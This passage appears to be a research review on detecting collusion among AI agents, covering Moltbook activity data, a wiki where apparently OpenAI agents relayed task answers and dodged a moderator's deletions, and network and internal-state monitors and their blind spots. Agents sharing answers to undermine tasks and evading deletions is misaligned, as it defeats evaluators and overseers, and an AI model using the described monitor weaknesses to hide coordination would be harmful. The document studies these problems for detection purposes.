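The data set is far from complete. Mukherjee and colleagues list 126,454 comments and replies for the busiest post, more than the whole data set contains. The data set also seems to contain few upvotes, because its 158,965 posts and comments slightly outnumber all the recorded actions. Agents that helped one another mainly by upvoting would therefore be hard to detect.

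By default, a coordination episode requires at least five different agents to act on the same item within ten minutes. Overlapping windows merge into one episode. This rule produced 5,479 episodes on posts and 13 on comments. The average post episode involved 8.78 agents and lasted about four minutes.

The four-minute average is inconsistent with another figure in the paper. Mukherjee and colleagues report that 98.33% of post episodes lasted less than 24 hours. If so, the other 1.67% lasted at least 1,440 minutes each, which alone would bring the average to at least 24 minutes. The four minutes may be a median, in which case most episodes were still very short.

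Mukherjee and colleagues varied the minimum number of agents and the window length to check whether their results depended on the rule. They compared each coordinated post with other posts from the same part of the site at about the same time. They defined early engagement as comments and upvotes in the first five days, and exposure as appearances in the feed snapshots.

| Minimum agents | Window (minutes) | Post episodes | Extra early engagement | Extra exposure |
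|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7,485 | 487% | 185% |
| 3 | 10 | 5,010 | 436% | 166% |
| 5 | 5 | 3,040 | 413% | 126% |
| 5 (default) | 10 | 5,479 | 506% | 243% |
| 7 | 5 | 3,211 | 402% | 112% |
| 7 | 10 | 2,058 | 352% | 102% |

Coordinated posts got more attention under every version of the rule. With a ten-minute window, however, raising the minimum from three agents to five increases the number of episodes from 5,010 to 5,479. A stricter rule can increase the count by splitting long episodes, but the paper also reports 5,479 coordinated posts, which implies one episode per post. Any post that satisfies the five-agent rule also satisfies the three-agent rule, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

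The extra engagement also comes partly from how coordination is defined. A post counts as coordinated only if several agents acted on it within minutes, and those same actions count as early engagement. The average post in the data has 1.8 comments, while the average episode has nearly nine agents, so coordinated posts would show far more engagement even if the bursts attracted nobody else. A fairer comparison would count only engagement after each burst.

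Exposure doesn't have this problem, but its figures are also inconsistent. The snapshots contain 3,100 appearances, so they can show at most 3,100 different posts. Mukherjee and colleagues say that 87% of coordinated posts appeared in at least one snapshot, which would be about 4,780 posts.

None of this shows that the agents colluded. The data set labels a post positive if Moltbook marked it as spam and several agents acted on it in a burst, and it labels an agent positive if the agent repeatedly took part in such bursts. A detector trained on these labels would learn to reproduce the spam filter's decisions. Agents that colluded without triggering the filter would count as negative examples.

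Bursts can also have innocent causes. Many Moltbook agents run on software that wakes them at fixed intervals to read the site's feed. If nine of them wake at about the same time and see the same new post at the top, they may all comment on it within minutes without having any other connection.

### Who was behind the accounts

One account on the social network X is linked to 2,328 of the agents in MoltGraph, about a fifth of the total, and no other account is linked to more than four. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that the account with 2,328 agents belongs to Moltbook's creator, who made many agents to maintain and test the site. When they excluded activity linked to the platform, the number of coordinated posts fell from 5,479 to 2,375.

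These accounts also have the strongest ties. Mukherjee and colleagues list the five pairs of agents that commented together on the most posts, from 100 to 211 per pair, and every pair includes an agent linked to the creator. An analyst who started with the strongest ties would therefore find accounts that may only have been doing maintenance.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports a clearer case of manipulation. Four accounts wrote 131,399 (32%) of the first 405,707 comments Li collected, and posted nearly all of theirs on 5 February. Li found 877 posts where at least two of the four accounts commented, typically 12 seconds apart. After the platform intervened, their share of comments fell to 0.5%.

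MoltGraph's default rule requires at least five agents, so it excludes smaller coalitions before any search for groups begins. It would miss these four accounts unless another agent joined them. A network without a minimum group size could show strong ties among the four, because they appeared together on so many posts.

Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, but the evidence is mixed. The timing suggests a single script working through a list of posts. But the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li accepts could mean several operators or a deliberate attempt to vary the text. If one person controlled the accounts, this was a familiar kind of fake-account fraud, not collusion among AI agents.

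Moltbook made such schemes easy. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. A flaw also let people post as any agent. Of the comments Li collected, 39% had no author's name. Treating the blank name as one agent would create an enormous false hub, but dropping those comments would remove more than a third of the record.

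Li tried to separate people from agents by how regularly they posted. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were autonomous by this measure, 55% were human-influenced and 30% fell in between.

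Some agents that nobody was directing would fail this test. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time scores √(1 − *p*). If it posts at one in five wake-ups, it scores 0.89, which Li would class as ambiguous. Outages can also raise the score. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours during the study, and an agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 48 hours scores about 1.5 unless the analyst removes the outage. The 55% figure may therefore overstate how many accounts people were steering.

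### The wiki incident

The best public record of AI agents colluding comes from a nearly abandoned programming wiki. Four independent researchers published the record on 4 September 2026 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

The agents worked on timed tasks that required figures from public statistics sites. Each task had five or six related questions, typically with a wait of ten to ninety minutes between them. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes how an agent that had reached the fourth question would write down the questions and its answers so that another agent still on the second could prepare. OpenAI had not intended the agents to be able to post online.

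| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents make their first edits and begin posting useful links |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator notices the edits and later spends weeks deleting pages |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, and agents begin messaging one another and sharing answers |
| 19 June | An agent notices that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order and creates a backup page whose name starts with ZZZ |
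| 21 June | Internet addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time |
| 22 June | The agents stop editing, apart from some activity on 1 and 2 July |

The investigators think OpenAI probably intervened just before the activity stopped. They define collusion as agents helping one another do better on a task by means their developers didn't intend. This definition doesn't require harm, but the agents did cause some. Their shared answers undermined the tasks, and the moderator had to clean up thousands of pages. The investigators couldn't see the agents' reasoning and don't know whether the tasks were for training or testing.

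Nobody knows how many agents took part, because the roughly 3,700 names in the record were self-chosen (*The Crowd in the Machine*, 2026). De Marzo and colleagues note that an agent could rename itself and that different agents sometimes used the same generic name. Roughly half the names referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

The record also leaves out some contacts. The wiki stored only edits longer than 64 characters, and the public data contain 14,591 of them. Shortly after the first report, researchers found agents, again apparently OpenAI's, posting messages and sharing data on several other websites (Fortune, 2026), so two agents with no tie on the wiki may have been in contact elsewhere.

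### Why a network test pointed the other way

Murtuza tested whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than chance would predict. The first version of the test was circular because it counted only pairs of edits by different agents.

Discarding same-agent pairs before the test can make a log wrongly appear to show strong coordination. For example, agent P edits a page three times, and agent Q then adds a reply. On another page, agent R makes three edits and agent S replies. If we count replies as edits, each page has six pairs of edits, three by the same agent and three by different agents, so 50% of all the pairs are cross-agent. When we shuffle the eight agent names at random across both pages, an average of 79% are cross-agent. The corrected test keeps all the pairs, so it shows that each agent's edits fall on the same page more often than chance would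 predict. If we discard the same-agent pairs first, the cross-agent share rises to 100%, which no shuffle can exceed.

For the corrected test, Murtuza paired edits made to the same page within 24 hours, regardless of who wrote them. The main version covered 606 names with at least five edits each and left out the busiest general pages. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.6%) were of edits by different agents. That share was significantly lower than in the shuffled logs, so agents' edits clustered with their own other edits more than chance would predict. The share was also lower than in the shuffled logs when Murtuza changed the minimum to one, three or ten edits.

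The p-values are a poor guide to the size of this effect because both tests gave the smallest value possible with Murtuza's 2,000 shuffles of the names. That value was 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, for the original one-sided test and twice that for the corrected two-sided test.

The agents did still collude. Murtuza searched the text of the edits and found 4,320 relay messages, 31.6% of the total, in which agents passed on or requested information. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33, because the agents used their own vocabulary, including "relay", "cohort" and "timer". All 132 messages that Murtuza checked contained at least one of the more reliable terms, so stray symbols probably didn't produce the count, but the check doesn't show how many messages the search missed.

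Both findings can be true because one long editing session can add more pairs to the count than several exchanges between agents. An agent that edits a page ten times in an afternoon creates 45 same-agent pairs. Another agent that reads the page and leaves one reply adds only ten cross-agent pairs, even though the reply may be the whole purpose of the page. An agent that copies an answer without writing anything adds no pairs.

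The test also had very little room to detect coordination. If all 606 agents had made the same number of edits, a random shuffle would make about 99.8% of pairs cross-agent. Coordination could raise that share by at most 0.2 percentage points, while ordinary editing sessions could lower it by much more. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination.

Shuffling names across the whole log creates a further bias. De Marzo and colleagues found that, among the agents that worked on the tasks, a name was typically active for only two hours. Its edits were therefore close together in time, but the shuffle scattered them over several weeks. A fairer null model would swap whole sessions between pages that were active at about the same time. If agents still met more often in the real log than in the swapped ones, that would be better evidence of coordination.

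### Pages that connect everyone

Murtuza left out eight general pages because they dominated the statistics. Adding them to the 2,647 other pages increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, so the eight pages accounted for 95% of the pairs. They also raised the cross-agent share to 95.2%, which an analyst could mistake for more coordination.

The largest was the wiki's front page, with 2,327 edits by 342 agents. In a projection that links any two agents who edited the same page, it alone would produce 58,311 links. That many links could cause modularity to miss fully connected coalitions of up to 18 agents, under the √(*m*/2) rule for its resolution limit.

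However, removing the front page also removes some of the agents' most important exchanges. The agents repeatedly overwrote the page, and the moderator restored it at least nine times. Murtuza therefore excluded hub pages only from the network analyses and kept them when counting relay messages and studying deletions.

An analyst could instead keep the front page but give it less weight, by dividing each link by the number of other agents who edited the page. Every page would then contribute a total of 1 to each of its editors' ties. The front page would no longer dominate the total weight, but a random walker could still leave a coalition through it. Suppose each member of a coalition has edited the front page and one private page. The walker takes the front page half the time, and from there it can land on any of 341 other agents. The chance that it uses only the private page for four jumps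 is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. The coalition would therefore appear as a separate group at short Markov times but not at longer ones.

De Marzo and colleagues found a simple explanation for why some pages became so busy. The wiki had no index, so agents found pages mainly through a list of recent edits. When an agent wrote on an existing page that was new to it, the page appeared in the last 100 edits 89% of the time. Agents chose among these pages roughly in proportion to each page's share of the 100 edits. Each new edit to a page therefore made it more visible to the next agent.

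A simulation of this rule closely matched the real data. Each simulated agent had a 26% chance of creating a new page and otherwise picked one of the last 100 edits at random. In the simulation, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten agents and 0.5% attracted at least 40, compared with 9.7% and 0.7% on the wiki. The simulated crowds formed without any agent knowing or preferring another.

This simulation could serve as a null model when searching for groups. An analyst could generate many artificial logs with the same rule, build a network from each, and look for agents in the real log that share pages more often than the rule predicts. This test would find lasting partnerships but miss most of what went wrong on the wiki, because strangers who followed the recent edits to an answer page were also colluding.

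The agents also copied names and wording. De Marzo and colleagues split 1,201 names into parts such as "Open", "Research" and "Scout" and found only 256 distinct ones. New agents used each part about as often as it appeared in the names they could see. Linking agents with similar names on this wiki would therefore mostly group agents that had arrived at about the same time, whereas fraud investigators often treat shared details as a sign of common control.

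The wording of an edit was better at predicting which page it was on than which agent wrote it. When a page's usual wording conflicted with the wording of recent edits elsewhere, agents used the page's wording 72% of the time. Grouping by writing style would therefore tend to produce one group per page.

### Did the deletions deter the agents?

Murtuza matched 3,969 of the moderator's 5,217 recorded deletions to pages with a known history. The pages averaged about 0.6 fewer edits in the week after deletion than in the week before, and this fall was not random noise (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). Murtuza suggests that deletions suppressed activity on a page more often than they provoked a response.

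The moderator's deletions probably didn't cause most of the fall. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents typically finished writing a page within about an hour, and that the moderator typically deleted it about 15 days after it was created. Nearly all pages would have been quiet from then on even if the moderator had not deleted them.

Most deletions came after the agents stopped editing on 22 June, which further distorts the comparison. Only 292 of the wiki's 4,024 pages were down when the agents stopped. The others were still up, or someone had restored them. If agents wrote a page on 20 June and the moderator deleted it on 24 June, the week before the deletion contains all the activity and the week after contains almost none, whether or not the deletion deterred anyone. If the moderator deleted the page on 5 July instead, both weeks are likely to be empty.

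The alphabetical order of the deletions allows a better test, because when the moderator reached a page depended partly on its name, not on how busy it was. Researchers could compare pages deleted before 22 June with pages of the same age that came later in the alphabet. They would need to leave out pages created after 19 June, because by then agents had begun choosing names that would keep their pages up longer.

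Some agents clearly weren't deterred. The public data link 62 edits, made under 53 different names, to the specific deletions they reversed. That is under 2% of all names, but few agents had a deleted page to restore, because most pages were still up when the agents left. The 62 recreations, compared with the 292 pages that stayed deleted, suggest that perhaps one deletion in six was reversed while the agents were active. This is a rough estimate, since the same page may have been recreated more than once.

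The recreations also show how a group can outlast its members. The agents typically ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so an agent that restored a page had often never interacted with the one that wrote it. Later agents got the information from the wiki.

### What bursts and hubs mean for a multiscale search

Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Murtuza ran a multiscale search for groups. Murtuza divided the wiki agents into two clusters by behaviour and network position. One cluster sent relay messages more often, and the other made more edits and had more central positions. The clusters reflect agents' roles and don't show who worked with whom.

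Linking every two agents that share an episode in MoltGraph makes the agents look tightly grouped. An episode with nine agents adds 36 links at once. Each agent is linked to about 50 others on average, and two agents linked to the same third agent are often linked to each other. The local clustering coefficient, which measures how often this happens, averages 0.61. Much of this clustering would appear even if agents had joined episodes at random. To measure the rest, an analyst would have to shuffle agents between episodes of the same size before building the network.

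Li's network of the same platform looks very different because it ties one agent to another when the first commented on the second's post. Its 22,620 agents have only about three outgoing ties each, and only 1% of the ties run in both directions. A community detection method might find clear groups in one network and almost none in the other, although both record activity on Moltbook in the same month.

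Mukherjee and colleagues propose multiplying each tie by log(1 + episode size) to reduce the influence of large bursts, but if size means the number of agents, this increases their influence. Each tie from a 50-agent burst gets a weight of 3.9, compared with 1.8 for a five-agent burst, and the larger burst also creates 1,225 ties instead of 10. Dividing each tie by the number of other participants, as with the wiki's front page, would work better.

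Short bursts can also make a group appear more stable than it is. If nine agents act together for four minutes and have few other ties, a random walker will stay among them for a long time, so this single event could make them appear as the same group over a wide range of Markov times. To guard against this, an analyst could run the search separately on odd and even days and keep only the groups that appear in both. On Moltbook, accounts that maintain the site would probably also pass this check, so the analyst would have to identify them separately.

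Hubs create the opposite problem by joining groups that have little to do with each other. In MoltGraph's agent network, 97% of agents belong to one connected component. The top 1% of agents account for 46% of betweenness, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others. Longer walks would soon leave a small coalition through these agents and enter unrelated groups. Removing the hubs once may not be enough, because *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that no agents on Moltbook kept a central position for long. An analyst would need to identify the hubs again for each period.

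A narrow time window can break up a hub without removing it. If agents are linked only when they edit the front page within ten minutes of each other, the page produces many small groups instead of one huge one. But on the wiki, a message might be useful to an agent that arrived an hour or a day later, and the tasks had waits of up to ninety minutes. A ten-minute window would miss many real relays, while Murtuza's 24-hour window includes many unrelated pairs of agents. The analyst would have to vary the window as well as the Markov time, and every extra combination adds another chance of a false alarm.

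A better test for the wiki would be to follow pages or tasks over time and check whether successive sets of agents keep using them in the same way. Comparing odd and even days can't help there, because most names disappear within hours. Following pages would also work when agents change their names, since the page stays the same.

The wiki data would allow a direct test of a multiscale method. The investigators who published the data sorted the task pages into families by the source of the question. De Marzo and colleagues count 679 such pages in 41 families, which gives known groups at two scales. Researchers could build a network of agents, scan it with Markov Stability, and use the adjusted Rand index to check whether the scan groups agents by page and then by family. Success would show that the method can find agents with a shared task in a messy log. The test wouldn't measure the false-alarm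 rate, because the log contains no teams known to be honest.

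## Experiments that recover coalitions from agents' internal states

The Moltbook and wiki logs record only what agents did, and agents that act alike may have no connection with each other. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) instead build a network from agents' internal states, split it in two, and then split each part again. This appears to be the experiment closest to a multiscale search for coalitions of AI agents, although it tested for teamwork, not collusion.

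### From internal states to a network

When a neural network processes an input, the units in its middle layers take on numerical values, which make up its hidden state. Berg and colleagues record each agent's hidden state many times and measure how much one agent's state reveals about another's. The measure is mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

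Suppose one unit in each of two agents is always either high or low. If both units are high in 40% of recordings, both are low in 40%, and each is high alone in 10%, the mutual information between them is about 0.28 bits. It would be 0 if the units were unrelated, and 1 bit if they always matched or were always opposite, so the measure can also link agents that do different things in a coordinated way.

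Real hidden states have many units with continuous values. To compare two small agents, Berg and colleagues pick eight units at random from each agent, sort each unit's values into eight bins, and average the mutual information over all 64 pairs of units, one from each agent. They use this average as the weight of the edge between the two agents.

The next step is to find the weakest place to cut the network. Simply minimising the weight of the cut edges would often slice off one loosely tied agent, so the method favours cuts with a low value of

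normalised cut = *c*/*d*₁ + *c*/*d*₂

where *c* is the weight of the cut edges, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the total degrees of the two parts. Suppose the eight accounts from the random-walk example were agents, with the same edge weights. Separating the two groups of four would score 0.065, separating one pair from the rest 0.258, and separating a single agent 1.143. The best cut is therefore between the fours.

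Checking every cut soon becomes impractical, because *n* agents allow 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 of them. Berg and colleagues use the two-way spectral split as a shortcut. They calculate the normalised Laplacian, *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *M* *D*^(−1/2), where *I* is the identity matrix, *M* contains the edge weights and *D* the degrees. They then assign each agent to a side of the cut by the sign of its entry in the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue. *Information Integration In Large Brain Networks* (2017) reports that a similar shortcut found the exact weakest cut in small samples of recordings from monkey brains.

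The shortcut always returns a cut, even if the agents form no groups. Berg and colleagues therefore divide the average edge weight within the two parts by the average weight between them. For the eight agents, this ratio is 4/0.1, or 40. A ratio near 1 means the cut is probably meaningless. If the ratio is high enough, the method cuts each part again. It stops when the parts become too small, the ratio falls below a threshold, or the cut changes from one run to the next.

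### Twelve agents in three groups

For the main test, Berg and colleagues trained 12 agents, each a small neural network, to choose among four actions. The agents formed three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. In every round, an agent received its own identity, a target given to its whole group, and a second target given only to it and its partner. Its reward depended on how many members of its group chose the group's most popular action, with a bonus if its partner made the same choice.

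After 20,000 rounds, edges were strongest between partners, weaker between other members of the same group, and weakest between agents in different groups. Berg and colleagues ran the experiment five times with different random starts. In four runs, the first cut separated one whole group from the other two. Only three of the 2,047 possible cuts do this, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. In the fifth run, the cut put one agent on the wrong side.

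Berg and colleagues report that the next round of cuts recovered all six pairs in every run, but their criterion is lenient. A pair counts as recovered if both members end up on the same side of the next cut. A cut that only separates the two remaining groups therefore "recovers" the four pairs in them without separating the pairs within each group.

The fifth run is also hard to explain. The first cut separated an agent from its partner, and later cuts within the parts could not reunite them, so the method should have missed at least one pair. The second round may have started from the true groups instead of the parts that the first cut produced.

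In another test, two agents swapped groups and partners after 10,000 rounds. The average reward dipped and then returned to its earlier level, but the edges shifted to match the new groups. The method recovered the new groups and pairs in all five runs.

Berg and colleagues say the agents' observable behaviour showed no lasting sign of the swap. That is true of the average reward, but a log of individual actions would probably have revealed the swap. Members of a group nearly always chose the same action, and each group had its own targets, so an analyst could have seen which group's choices the two agents now matched.

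### The false coalitions

As a negative control, Berg and colleagues also trained 12 agents separately. Each agent belonged to one of three groups and learned its group's fixed rule for turning eight random numbers into one of four actions. The agents exchanged no messages, shared no parameters, and received no rewards that depended on one another. When later given the same inputs, members of a group chose the same action 98.4% of the time.

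Two standard clustering methods found the three groups perfectly from the agents' behaviour, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.00. Berg and colleagues call these groups false positives because no information had passed between the agents. Clustering the internal states scored only 0.22, and the average edge was 1.01 times as strong within clusters as between them.

The two scores may not be directly comparable. If the internal method made only one cut, even a perfect separation of one group from the other two would have scored only 0.52. The ratio of 1.01 is clearer evidence that the internal states had no groups.

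This result depended on giving each agent its own random inputs during measurement. If two agents have learned the same rule and see the same input, their hidden states will vary together even if the agents have never had contact. Berg and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the measurement with shared inputs, which made the three false groups appear in the internal states too.

However, independent inputs also guarantee that the test finds nothing. These agents have no memory and send no messages, so after training, each agent's hidden state depends only on its current input. If the inputs are independent, so are the hidden states, and the true mutual information is zero for every pair. The 12 agents in the main test would also have passed with independent inputs, even though they had learned to coordinate.

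By the same reasoning, the groups in the main test must have come from shared inputs. Members of a group saw the same group target, and partners also saw the same pair target. Even untrained networks could show this pattern if their hidden states reflected their inputs. After the swap, the edges could have started to change as soon as the two agents received their new groups' targets, before they learned anything. A comparison with untrained agents would show how much training contributed, but Berg and colleagues don't report one.

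The experiment therefore shows that the method can find agents that receive the same information, at two levels of grouping. That could help expose a coalition with a secret channel, because only its members would receive the messages, but an honest team with a private briefing would produce the same result.

Small samples also make estimates of mutual information too high, as Riedl (2025) warns in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. With eight bins per unit and 150 recordings, the usual approximation of this excess is 7²/(2 × 150), so two unrelated units would appear to share about 0.16 nats (0.24 bits). The excess is similar for every edge, which pulls the ratio toward 1 and can hide weak groups. An analyst could estimate it by shuffling the order of one agent's recordings and recalculating the mutual information.

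### Repeated cuts and Markov time

The first cut is the split that Markov Stability typically finds at very long Markov times. Repeated cutting then divides large groups into smaller ones, while a scan from short to long Markov times finds the small groups first. Both methods find the groups of four and the pairs among the eight agents.

A scan over Markov times and a two-way cut can give different results when there are three groups. If the groups are equally large and equally separate, the correct three-way partition scores 1.5 times as high at every Markov time as a partition that separates one group and merges the other two. A scan can therefore find all three groups at once, while a two-way cut has to merge two of them first. The second eigenvector also isn't unique in this case. If one group's values in it happen to be close to zero, noise can put that group's members on both sides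 of the cut, which may be why the agent was misplaced.

Repeated cutting can also permanently separate members of a coalition that spans two honest teams. Suppose two teams of four agents have edges of weight 1 within each team and 0.1 between teams, except that the two colluders, one from each team, share an edge of weight 2. The first cut separates the teams, so no later cut can put the colluders in the same group. A Markov scan partitions the whole network again at each step. In the linear approximation, the best partition at Markov times between about 0.45 and 0.65 puts the two colluders in their own group and the other agents in two groups of three.

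Repeated cutting has an advantage over a scan because it doesn't need a single scale that suits every group. It can divide one part of the network into small groups and leave another whole. But it has no direct equivalent of a long plateau over Markov times. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on the same agents.

### Four names in one prompt

Berg and colleagues also applied their method to a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, using four names in a prompt (Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave) in place of separate agents. They treated the model's internal values at each name as that agent's hidden state. Each test used 200 prompts that described the same relationships in different words, and they repeated it with five sets of prompts.

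The method found the teams in all five sets when the prompts described two teams of two, but gave inconsistent cuts when they described one team of four. It also followed a change of teams in all five sets, and it found teams that the prompts implied without naming, for instance by describing a report that Alice handed to Bob. The effect was consistent but small. In the basic test, the average edge was only 1.09 times as strong within teams as between them.

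Berg and colleagues then tested prompts in which the team labels conflicted with the described interactions. The labels put Alice with Bob and Carol with Dave, but Alice worked closely with Carol while Bob and Dave worked alone. The table shows how clearly the second eigenvector separated the names in each of two ways. A value near 1 means a clean split, and a value near 0 means no split.

| Prompt | Alice and Bob apart from Carol and Dave | Alice and Carol apart from Bob and Dave |
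|---|---|---|
| Labels and interactions agree | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Labels and interactions conflict | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Interactions only | 0.05 | 0.99 |

The labels completely overrode the interactions. If the same happens with real agents, an operator that names each agent's team in the agent's instructions may recover only its own team list and miss a coalition whose members come from different teams.

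The last row also shows a weakness of two-way cuts. Bob and Dave worked alone, but the method grouped them because it has to put every agent on one side or the other. An analyst who treated both sides as coalitions would wrongly accuse Bob and Dave of colluding.

Word order may explain some of the results. Berg and colleagues shuffled the names and varied which team came first, but in their example prompts, teammates' names still appear close together. A language model's hidden state at one word depends on the words before it, so nearby names might have similar hidden states for that reason alone. Berg and colleagues describe this part of the study as a bridge to language models and say that tests on agents that really interact are still needed.

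### Tests on language models that interact

No one seems to have replicated the study, but other researchers have clustered interacting language-model agents. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents play two cooperative games, one in which they had to elect a leader and one in which they voted to remove members. Each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two other agents it chose. The agents came from several model families, and the rules did not reward them for favouring their own family.

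Del Giudice and colleagues strengthened the link between two agents each time one voted the way the other had just told it to. They then found communities with the Louvain algorithm and used adjusted mutual information to compare these with the model families. Like the adjusted Rand index, this score is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

The scores were between 0.02 and 0.08 when agents couldn't see one another's model families, and between 0.24 and 0.76 when they could. When the researchers shuffled the model-family labels so that agents carried the wrong ones, the communities still followed the labels, with scores between 0.18 and 0.69. The labels also reduced the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%.

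This is good evidence that community detection can recover groups from the messages and votes of real language-model agents, without access to their internal states. But the researchers already knew which labels to look for, and nobody had told the agents to collude. The experiment also used only one resolution. These communities would be false alarms for an analyst looking for collusion, because a name tag alone was enough to create them.

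*TerraLingua* (2026) applies community detection to a simulated world of language-model agents, using an algorithm that lets groups overlap. It adds up interactions over the whole simulation, so a group can include agents that never existed at the same time. That could help trace a scheme that outlives its members, as on the wiki, but the members of such a group may never have coordinated with each other.

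Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, come closer to Berg and colleagues' idea because they compare internal states without training on labelled examples of collusion. They convert each agent's internal state into a weighted list of words the model is disposed to say. For each pair of agents, they measure how strongly the two share each word, then subtract their average overlap with the other agents on that word. If two of four agents each give a word 4% of their weight and the others give it none, the pair scores 0.04 for that word. If all four give it 4%, the pair scores 0, so words that all the agents share because of the task cancel out.

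Molinari and Bettineschi tested this on simulated tasks with four agents, two of which sometimes had secret instructions to collude. The results below are averages over four language models.

| Task | Rounds observed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Committee discussions | 1 | 0.78 |
| Committee discussions | 3 | 0.92 |
| Card game with hidden signals | 7 | 0.99 |
| Tasks in which agents had different roles | 1 | 0.52 |

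The method relies on honest agents being interchangeable. In tasks where their roles differed, honest pairs also shared words that the others didn't, and detection was no better than guessing. These tasks also allowed only one observation per agent, which probably made detection harder. With four agents, the method can divide them into two pairs but can't identify which pair is colluding. In the committee and card tasks, it found the right division in an average of at least 98% of the collusion cases it detected, compared with 33% by chance.

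In this test, the models read recorded conversations instead of producing their own. The colluders also shared secret instructions, so the method may partly detect that common input, as in Berg and colleagues' main test. Mohsin and Rahman found a similar problem with activation probes, which mostly detected that an agent had been told to collude.

Agents in a conversation can't have independent inputs, because each one's output becomes the other's input. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) describes a possible substitute, which is to compare real conversation partners with artificial pairs drawn from different conversations. People's wording was much more alike in real pairs than in artificial ones, but for language-model agents the difference was small, which suggests that most of the agents' similarity came from shared training. Pairing agents from separate runs of the same task could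 provide a similar baseline for mutual information.

### Harm without a secret exchange

Berg and colleagues want to ignore agents that act alike without exchanging information, so their method could miss tacit collusion. If the agents in the negative control had been sellers that separately learned to charge high prices, customers would have overpaid, and the test of internal states would still have found no coalition.

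Language-model sellers can also divide up a market without communicating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an experiment in which two firms could each sell two products. Each firm withdrew from the product on which its rival had lower costs.

Tacit colluders may still obtain information about each other. In the classic strategy, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes, they reward high prices and punish cuts, so they have to watch one another's prices. Rose and colleagues count observing another agent's past actions as a form of communication, so some of these cases would meet their definition of collusion.

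Mutual information between sellers' hidden states would be a poor way to detect colluding sellers, because sellers that see the same market prices will have related hidden states whether they collude or compete. Giving each seller independent prices during measurement would remove the relationship in both cases. A better test would be to show a seller a rival's price cut and check whether the seller retaliates.

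Riedl's experiment shows that information measures can detect some coordination among agents that exchange no messages. Ten agents each proposed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low, so they did better if some adjusted their guesses differently from others. Riedl compared the results with data shuffled in two ways. One broke the link between agents and their guesses, and the other shifted the agents' histories in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but disrupted its timing relative to the others. Only groups whose agents were assigned personalities and told to think about what others might do developed both stable differences between agents and complementary contributions toward the target.

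A network of pairs can miss this kind of coordination entirely. Suppose agents A and B each act half the time, independently and at random, and C acts only when exactly one of them does. One agent's action gives no information about either of the others', so all three edges have a weight of zero, even though any two agents' actions determine the third's. Riedl also measures how much more three agents reveal together than the most informative pair does. This test could be added to Berg and colleagues' method, though the number of triples grows quickly with the number of agents.

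### Agents that nobody can inspect

A monitor can use internal states to find a coalition only if it has access to them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms where several organisations deploy agents under common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Berg and colleagues' method fits the first kind best. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, points out that no organisation can look inside another's models, so a monitor that covers several organisations has to rely on messages, actions and timing.

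An operator that can inspect only 6 of 12 agents can measure 15 of the 66 possible edges. It can't measure any edge between its own agents and other companies' agents, which is where a coalition between companies would appear.

If the organisations gave an auditor access to their agents' internal states, the auditor could use mutual information to compare agents that run different models, because it doesn't require the models' internal units to correspond. Molinari and Bettineschi's method works only when all the agents run the same model. But the auditor would still need many matched recordings from each pair of agents to estimate mutual information, and agents that run for only an hour, like those on the wiki, might not provide enough.

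## Experiments that look for collusion in messages, actions and model internals

Besides comparing agents' hidden states pair by pair, monitors can look for coalitions by measuring how much a group harms its team's performance, analyzing the agents' messages, or scoring each agent's internal state separately and then combining the scores. A network method would be useful only if it outperformed these monitors or found coalitions that they miss.

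### Collusion as a loss to the team

Nakamura and colleagues use tasks in which a formula turns the agents' choices into a team score. In one task, agents with different skills and free hours each claim a software ticket. A group of two or more agents colludes if its choices lower the score by at least a chosen amount Δ:

*F*(best choices for the team) − *F*(the group's choices, the others' normal choices) ≥ Δ

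*F* is the team score, and the regret is the best possible score minus the score the team earned. Suppose the best division of three tickets among three agents earns 25 points. If two agents privately agree to take the tickets they like and the team earns only 20, the regret is 5. When the best possible score can't be found, the regret is measured against the score of the same team working normally.

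The definition measures harm but can't distinguish collusion from honest mistakes, because two honest agents that misjudge their own skills could also make the team lose 5 points. It also requires a suspect group. The researchers can use regret to measure the damage the coalition does because they chose its members, but regret can't find a coalition whose members are unknown.

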